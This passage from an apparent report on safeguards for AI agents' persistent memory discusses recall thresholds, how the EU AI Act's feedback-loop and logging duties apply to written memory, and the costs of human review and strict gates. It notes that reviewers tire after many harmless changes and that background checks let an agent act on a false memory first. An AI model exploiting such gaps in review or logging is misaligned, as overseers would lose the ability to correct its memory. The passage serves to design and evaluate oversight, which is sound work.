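The bar on untrusted sources and the saved earlier version are still easy to justify, because each has a specific function that anyone can check in the software. The recall thresholds are harder to justify. They keep the file short, but they could help or harm accuracy, depending on whether the memories an agent uses most are also the most likely to be true. An operator could test this by planting true and false notes and counting how many of each the sweep promotes.

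### Legal duties

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act bear on these loops. Both apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. Article 12 requires systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.

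It isn't obvious how Article 15 applies to written memory. An agent that changes its behaviour by rewriting its notes has learned in the ordinary sense, but a provider might argue that the model itself hasn't changed. The article also refers to biased outputs, but a false belief about a server's file limit isn't biased in the usual legal sense.

The logging duty doesn't specifically require a record of which memory came from which. The Act separately requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A lesson can easily stay in memory longer than that, and by then the log that would explain it may be gone.

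As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date for a particular system depends on the amended text. A personal assistant that remembers travel plans or uploads reports would normally not count as high-risk.

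### What the safeguards cost

The main drawback of review is the time it takes. If a sweep makes 30 changes a night and a person spends one minute on each, reviewing one agent takes about 15 hours a month. Few people would keep this up, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may stop reading them closely. It makes more sense to review only changes that replace an existing entry, go into preloaded text or affect an instruction.

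An agent that completes 50 web tasks a day, each with a record of 90,000 tokens, produces roughly 7 gigabytes of text a year, which is cheap to store. Searching those records and keeping them secure costs more.

Strict gates also discard useful lessons. When different models voted on lessons, they rejected 18% of the correct ones. OpenClaw's recall thresholds will tend to lose knowledge that is important but rarely needed, such as how to restore a server after a failure. SSGM's checks would also slow down every write, so its paper suggests accepting changes at once and checking them later in the background. The agent could then act on a false memory before the check runs.

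A log that nobody can alter is the best record for correcting an agent's memory, but it can conflict with the EU's data protection law. Under that law, people can in many cases require an organisation to erase their personal data. One solution is to encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy the key on request. The log stays intact, but nobody can read that person's records.

Any lessons drawn from those records would remain, and the operator would have to find and remove the ones that contain personal data. A lesson without personal data could stay, but nobody could check it against its source. The operator could keep such a lesson only if other records support it. Doyle's system applies the same rule to a belief that has lost one of its reasons.
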